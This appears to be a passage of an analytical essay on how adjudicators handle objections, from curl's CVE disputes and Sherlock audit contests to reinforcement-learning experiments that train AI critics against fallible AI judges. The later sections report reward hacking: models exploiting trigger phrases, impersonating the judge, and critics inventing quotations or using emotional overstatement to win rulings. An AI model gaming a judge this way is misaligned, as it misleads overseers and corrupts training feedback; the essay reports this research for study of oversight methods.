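The first formal appeal against one of curl's rulings was over whether a bug deserved a CVE, an entry in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities. The reporter had found that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for an address that begins with a dot. The maintainers fixed the bug but thought an attack too unlikely to justify a CVE, so the reporter appealed to MITRE, which had the final say. As Stenberg recounts in *a CVE dispute* (2026), MITRE contacted the maintainers in February, asked for their reasoning again in May and June, received much the same answer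 each time, and then agreed with them. By then the curl project had published 57 vulnerabilities under its own authority. One failed appeal is very little evidence of how many of the other rulings were right, since a reporter who expects to lose after four months may not bother to appeal.

### The adjudicator's time

Critics have no reason to count the time adjudicators spend on a ruling, because it doesn't affect what the critics gain. At curl, a ruling took anywhere from hours to several days, usually for several of the seven people on the security team (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). A critic who spends five minutes on a report can use up a day of other people's work.

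Since late October 2026, curl has required people to file less serious reports in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) says the maintainers are overloaded and calls the change part of a "survival strategy". If overloaded adjudicators also rule less carefully, J falls, checking becomes less worthwhile to critics, and even more unchecked reports arrive. That last step is a prediction of the model, but curl's recent experience doesn't support it, because the quality of its reports rose while its maintainers were under the most pressure.

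Even nearly perfect objections can overwhelm the person who has to rule on them. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026) describes how the computer scientist Donald Knuth has long credited the first person to find an error in some of his books with a "hexadecimal dollar", worth $2.56. In *Moratorium* (2026), Knuth announced that error reports sent after November 25 would have to wait, because readers with AI systems were sending them faster than he could read them. A random sample showed that the vast majority of recent reports repeated errors that others had already reported.

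A correct report can earn nothing because someone else reported the error first. The model can account for this by multiplying the chance of success by q, the probability that nobody has reported the error before. If q is 0.1, an objection that is certain to be valid succeeds only one time in ten, even with a perfect adjudicator. Readers can't see the unread reports, so they can't use them to estimate q. Knuth plans to post an updated list of known errors for each book before looking at new reports on it. Readers will then be able to check for repeats themselves, which takes far less work than having Knuth do it.

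### Contests with penalties and appeals

Sherlock, a security company, has tried several ways of penalizing invalid objections. It ran contests to find flaws in smart contracts, programs that control assets such as cryptocurrency on a blockchain. Hundreds of researchers examined the same code, and those whose findings the judges accepted shared a prize.

Sherlock at first charged researchers a cash penalty for invalid submissions. It later dropped the penalty and instead withholds a researcher's winnings until they have submitted at least two valid issues and at least 20% of their lifetime submissions have been valid. The company explained that every contest brought in hundreds of invalid issues, which took a lot of time to review. The two-issue condition deals with the problem that made curl's bans ineffective, because a new account can't collect anything for one lucky guess.

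The 20% rule does little to deter researchers with good records from filing invalid reports. According to Sherlock's awards for 2025, the most accurate researchers had about 85% of their submissions ruled valid. One of them had 28 valid findings, which implies about 33 submissions. On that year's record alone, this researcher could have filed another 107 invalid reports before dropping below 20%. For a researcher close to the limit, one more invalid report can hold up everything they have won. The rule therefore mainly deters people who are wrong more than four times out of five, who may be the only people it was meant to deter.

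Invalid submissions are common even when a lot of money is at stake. In a four-week contest on software for the Ethereum blockchain, with a prize pool of $2 million, researchers made 366 submissions. *SPECA* (2026) lists 101 valid issues at all levels of severity, about 28% of the number of submissions. *Beyond Code Reasoning* (2026) counts only 15 from the same contest as valid at low severity or above, or 4%. The difference comes from "informational" findings, which are improvements that the software's developers accepted but that had no direct effect on security. The organizers set severity by how much of the network a flaw could affect, and even a medium rating required more than 5% of it.

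Critics who check their findings before submitting them can do far better. *Shuttle* (2026) describes an AI system for finding flaws that was entered in a contest ending in November 2026. Filters removed duplicates and findings outside the contest's rules, then tested whether each remaining flaw really worked. The judges ruled 78 of the 84 submissions valid (93%), and the team finished third among 896 participants. This is a single result reported by the system's developers, and critics who do badly are less likely to write a paper about it. The 93% also covers every level of severity. The nearest equivalent for Anthropic's scan of curl is the 91% of reports that identified a real problem, so the two systems may have been about equally good at finding faults. They may have differed more in how well their claims matched what the adjudicators wanted.

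Sherlock's contests also had a formal appeal. According to Sherlock's *Judging*, researchers had 24 hours after the preliminary results to request one. Each appeal used up points from their standing as judges, even if they won. The lead judge made the preliminary ruling on any contested issue and also ruled on the appeal. A judge employed by the company supervised and stepped in only when a decision was clearly wrong. An appeal to the same judge is probably not much of a safeguard, since the NeurIPS chairs rarely conceded that their own committee had been wrong.

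Sherlock's *The Lead Judge's Role* describes an earlier version of the rules, under which the company decided appeals and cut the lead judge's pay for each one that succeeded. The percentage cut was ten times the percentage of submissions whose rulings changed, so in Sherlock's hypothetical example, a judge would lose 10% of their pay for 3 successful appeals in a contest with 300 submissions. This gave judges a reason to rule accurately, but also a reason to argue against appeals, which they had to comment on. They lost no pay for wrong rulings that nobody appealed.

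Sherlock's accuracy figure is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The company says the first round of judging, in which researchers could earn money for correct votes, often settled 90% of issues "accurately" within a day. "Accurately" presumably means in agreement with the final result, so a mistake that these judges shared with the lead judge would be counted as accurate.

By October 2026, Sherlock had replaced the contests with Audit Engine, a service in which an AI system is the judge. When Sherlock introduced the service, it described a third verdict, "Invalid but Interesting", for useful analysis that doesn't establish a flaw. If that verdict reduces a critic's penalty, it would encourage people to file honest but uncertain objections. It would also encourage false objections that are merely well written, unless the system can tell the two kinds apart.

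### Paying people to look

A bounty pays nothing to someone who spends a week checking a sound paper and correctly finds no errors. ERROR, a program based at the University of Bern that checks published research, instead pays reviewers a fee for examining a paper and a bonus that grows with the seriousness of any errors they find.

Unlike a larger bounty, the fee can reduce the gain from spurious objections, because the bonus can be small if the fee covers the cost of the search. Suppose that a reviewer has already collected the fee and can add an objection to the review for a cost of 0.02, and that the adjudicator upholds 20% of false objections (f = 0.2) and 80% of valid ones (s = 0.8). With a bonus of 1, the reviewer expects to gain 0.18 from an objection they know is false. With a bonus of 0.1, they expect to gain nothing from it, but a valid objection still earns them 0.06 on average.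 However, the program also pays the fee to reviewers who hardly look.

ERROR asks authors for consent before reviewing their papers, so those who take part are probably unusually confident in their work or unusually willing to hear that it is wrong. The share of objections it upholds would therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if critics could choose any paper.

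## What critics learn when trained against a fallible judge

An AI critic can end up filing the same objections as a person who files them for money and calculates which are worth filing. The critic doesn't need to make that calculation, because after each batch of rulings its developers adjust it to write more of whatever succeeded. This training rewards anything that raises the chance of success, P = f + J·v, whether the critic makes more valid objections (raising v) or finds spurious ones that the judge tends to uphold (raising f).

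### From rulings to rewards

In reinforcement learning, the critic writes several objections to the same piece of work and a judge rules on each one. An upheld objection earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

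If the judge upholds two of eight objections, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successful objections have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six have −0.58. The software then changes the critic slightly, making objections like the successful two more likely and those like the other six less likely. If the judge upholds all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that piece of work.

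Most research on how a judge's mistakes affect training is about models that solve problems, not models that criticize solutions. The same reasoning should apply to critics, since rewarding a wrong answer is much like upholding a false objection. For a problem solver, s is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

### Random mistakes

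Suppose the judge's mistakes are random, so that nothing about the wording of an objection affects its chances except whether it is valid. Valid objections then earn J more than spurious ones on average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to a model trained with GRPO. If w is the share of its outputs that are wrong, then

rate of change of w = −η · (J / σ) · w² · (1 − w)²

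Here η sets the size of each training step and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Both are positive, so wrong outputs gradually disappear if J is above zero and take over if J is below zero. When Rad and colleagues corrupted the test results for Python programs by known amounts, accuracy on new problems rose or fell as the formula predicts.

Training still takes more rulings when J is low. The number needed to detect that valid objections earn more than spurious ones is proportional to (s(1 − s) + f(1 − f)) / J². A judge with s = 0.6 and f = 0.4 would have to make 13.5 times as many rulings as one with s = 0.8 and f = 0.2.

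In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which reduced J to 0.2. The model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But a different model collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though J was higher, at 0.4, so the formula must omit something that affects learning. If the training budget is fixed, slower learning can also leave a model permanently less accurate.

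Under the formula, nothing changes when w is 1, because the model produces no right outputs to reinforce. A critic that must object to a flawless proof is always in this position, because it has no valid objection to make. Any consistent difference in its rewards therefore comes from the kinds of spurious objection the judge prefers.

### Mistakes that training finds

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a judge's mistakes follow a pattern. The researchers trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a judge that was always right except for one mistake they had built in. The judge accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" in one version and "python" in another.

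According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct judge, but stopped at 64.3% with "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% with "python". The two words had different effects because an answer that began with "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum properly, while with "python" the model wrote something that looked like a computer program and made up its output.

Wrongly rejecting good work did less harm than wrongly accepting bad work. When the judge rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy recovered. A critic whose judge rejects valid objections in an unusual format could presumably learn to use a different one.

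An adjudicator's J (s − f) can be high before a critic is trained against it and zero afterward. Suppose an adjudicator upholds 80% of valid objections (s = 0.8) and 20% of spurious ones (f = 0.2), but also upholds every objection that contains a certain phrase. If the phrase appears in 1% of spurious objections, f rises only to 0.208, which hardly anyone would notice. Once a critic has learned to use the phrase every time, the adjudicator upholds all its objections, so s and f are both 1 and J is zero.

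Egashira and colleagues found that even a judge's initial error rate can be misleading. One judge accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. When they changed it to accept these small errors in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models did worse. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on medical questions scored 0.46 with one AI judge and 0.37 with another, although the second judge agreed more closely with the reference judges. Training with a very weak judge could still leave a model worse than it was before.

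These patterns also appear when no one plants them. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept answers with a standard opening. The model trained against it learned to produce "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Checking some rulings against the truth helps, but how many need checking depends on the judge's mistake. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty judge with a correct one at regular intervals. In the milder cases, a correct judge every ten steps fixed most of the damage, but preventing a collapse took one every second step. The models usually kept producing the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with right answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026) show that the rewards seen during training are generally not enough to detect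 which wrong answers a judge is accepting, so someone has to supply separate information about what is correct.

### A generator and a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class at Google DeepMind to play two roles. The generator solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic argued that the solution was wrong. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. Each role's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes went to the generator, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The judge stayed the same throughout, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

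In early runs with no word limit, the critic's output grew longer and it won on almost all the problems. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for length, a bias that human reviewers share. A judge that always sides with the critic has a J of zero, so the generator can't learn any mathematics from its rulings. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post with the same title as the paper that the generator's accuracy collapsed.

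The researchers then limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalized it for going over. With these limits, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than it did without a critic. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the true answers determined the reward. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between those last two figures, although this estimate relies on a single run with the true answers.

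The two-point gain is small, and the difference after the peak matters more. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When training was less than a third complete, it had already learned to impersonate the judge or the absent critic in about 90% of its solutions. Accuracy stayed near its peak when a critic was included. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment is valuable.

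The critic became less honest. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end, although about three-quarters of the solutions had the right answer. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also complained about ambiguities in the problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The critic behaved the same way under a second set of instructions, which were to make the strongest case against every solution, so the rewards mattered more than the instructions.

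Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this because they discard the critic after training and keep only the generator. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the facts, and they consider lying compatible with the procedure. That makes sense if the aim is to train a better mathematician, but the experiment is much less encouraging for producing a critic whose objections people can trust.

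The word limit also has a drawback, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. The limit didn't stop the critic from using bold type, capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws either. A better judge might make a looser limit possible. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a measure of how much padding sways AI judges was 0.55 for a small model and about 0.13 for stronger ones, so padding still swayed the stronger models, but much less.

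In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the generator reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a reply made no difference. An author's reply may therefore matter most when the adjudicator can't check the objection without help.

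They also tried rewarding a critic for telling the truth, which requires an answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's rulings may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too hard to persuade.

Models may also transfer what they learn about a judge to new problems more easily than what they learn about mathematics. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on true answers lost much more of its reward on new problems than the one trained on the judge's rulings. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. A critic that learned to exploit a judge in one field could then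 do so in another.

### Rising accuracy and spurious critiques

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a different result in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the harder questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer of their two procedures, the critic criticized a solution, the generator replied, and the critic gave a final response.

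The generator's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between the results of training with a judge but no critic and training with the true answers. But after the first 50 steps of the longer procedure, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution inadequate in strong, emotional language. It often began by agreeing that a solution was correct, then declared it wrong in its final statement, when the generator could no longer respond. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was a copy of the model that was arguing.

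Accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because the generator needs only a difference in rewards between correct and incorrect solutions. If a judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and 95% of incorrect ones, a correct solution is four times as likely to be accepted. The generator can learn from such a judge even though most people who submit sound work would lose their disputes before it.

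Wells and colleagues blame two features of the procedure. The critic earned reward only when the judge rejected a solution, whether or not it deserved rejection, and the critic spoke last. They report one training run per setup and say they worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. Their results are better evidence of how a critic can exploit a judge than of how much debate helps.

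Kenton and colleagues think the difference arose partly because the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them well. Wells and colleagues had limited each turn, including the reasoning behind it, to 768 tokens (roughly 600 words), which Kenton and colleagues describe as an artificial way to weaken the model. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, so both the generator and the critic had more to learn.

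This explanation is plausible because when most solutions are correct, a critic has few valid objections to make and many chances to practice spurious ones. But the two experiments also have a lot in common. Kenton and colleagues' critic spoke last in their main procedure, received no reward for honesty, and overwhelmed the judge until they limited it to 150 words. The tighter limit may explain as much of the difference as the harder problems do.

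### When the judge checks the critic's claims

A critic may help without any training on the judge's rulings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of AI models on programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. In each pair, the stronger model argued and the weaker one judged. The critic could agree or disagree with a proposed solution, so it never had to make an objection it considered false.

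Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairs, raising the judge's score by 14 to 16 points under the main instructions. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, it changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, and neither change was statistically significant. Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many of the right ones as before.

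In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at classifying solutions, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judges checked much less for themselves once they had a critique to read, summarizing the disagreement instead of testing it. Because there were only five pairs and these two differences always appeared together, the experiment can't show which matters more. A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), adds mathematics problems and again finds that debate helps only judges above some level of ability.

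It is less clear whether training the critic helps. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used only ten programming questions and imitated training by generating up to 20 versions of an answer and keeping the one that did best with the judge. Adding a critic stopped the selected answers from getting worse as the number of versions grew. Selecting the critic's arguments in the same way produced small further gains that were not statistically significant. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, critics that did not learn alongside the generator were no better than no critic.

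### From AI judges to people

The judges in all these training experiments were AI models or automatic tests. The argument about random mistakes depends only on s and f, so it should hold for human judges too. The warning about patterns should also hold, because any style that reliably wins rulings will become more common, whoever makes the rulings. The specific tricks are less likely to carry over. An editor would probably notice a critic who wrote in capital letters or pretended to be the editor, but might not notice one who added plausible technical detail.

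The size of the effects may not carry over from AI judges to people either. Carro and colleagues found that human judges became more accurate after reading debates, and they also gave the same kind of debates to AI judges. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. If two AI judges can respond this differently to debates, neither is a safe substitute for human judges.

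There is much less evidence about critics trained on human rulings. In an early example, OpenAI's 2024 work on code critics, critics trained on human ratings helped people find bugs but also reported invented bugs and nitpicks. AI models also invent problems without this training, so the ratings may not have caused these mistakes. But ratings can encourage invented bugs if the raters don't run the code, because an invented bug then looks as good as a real one. People seem vulnerable to this, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models.

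Training a critic directly on human rulings would take a great deal of work. Wells and colleagues used 512 debates in each training step, so 100 steps required 51,200. People would need about 850 hours to judge that many at one minute each, and few technical disputes take only a minute. Developers can instead train an AI judge to imitate a smaller number of human rulings, but the critic can then exploit both the people's biases and the AI judge's errors in imitating them.

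*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a procedure that tolerates a few systematic errors by the human judge. The critic can replace the judge's answers on a small share of questions, and the other side wins only if its argument survives those changes. With unlimited computing power, this rewards arguments that don't depend on the judge always being right, but its effect is less clear when the debaters have realistic limits. The procedure also protects only against errors on a small share of questions, and a preference for long or technical objections could affect far more rulings.
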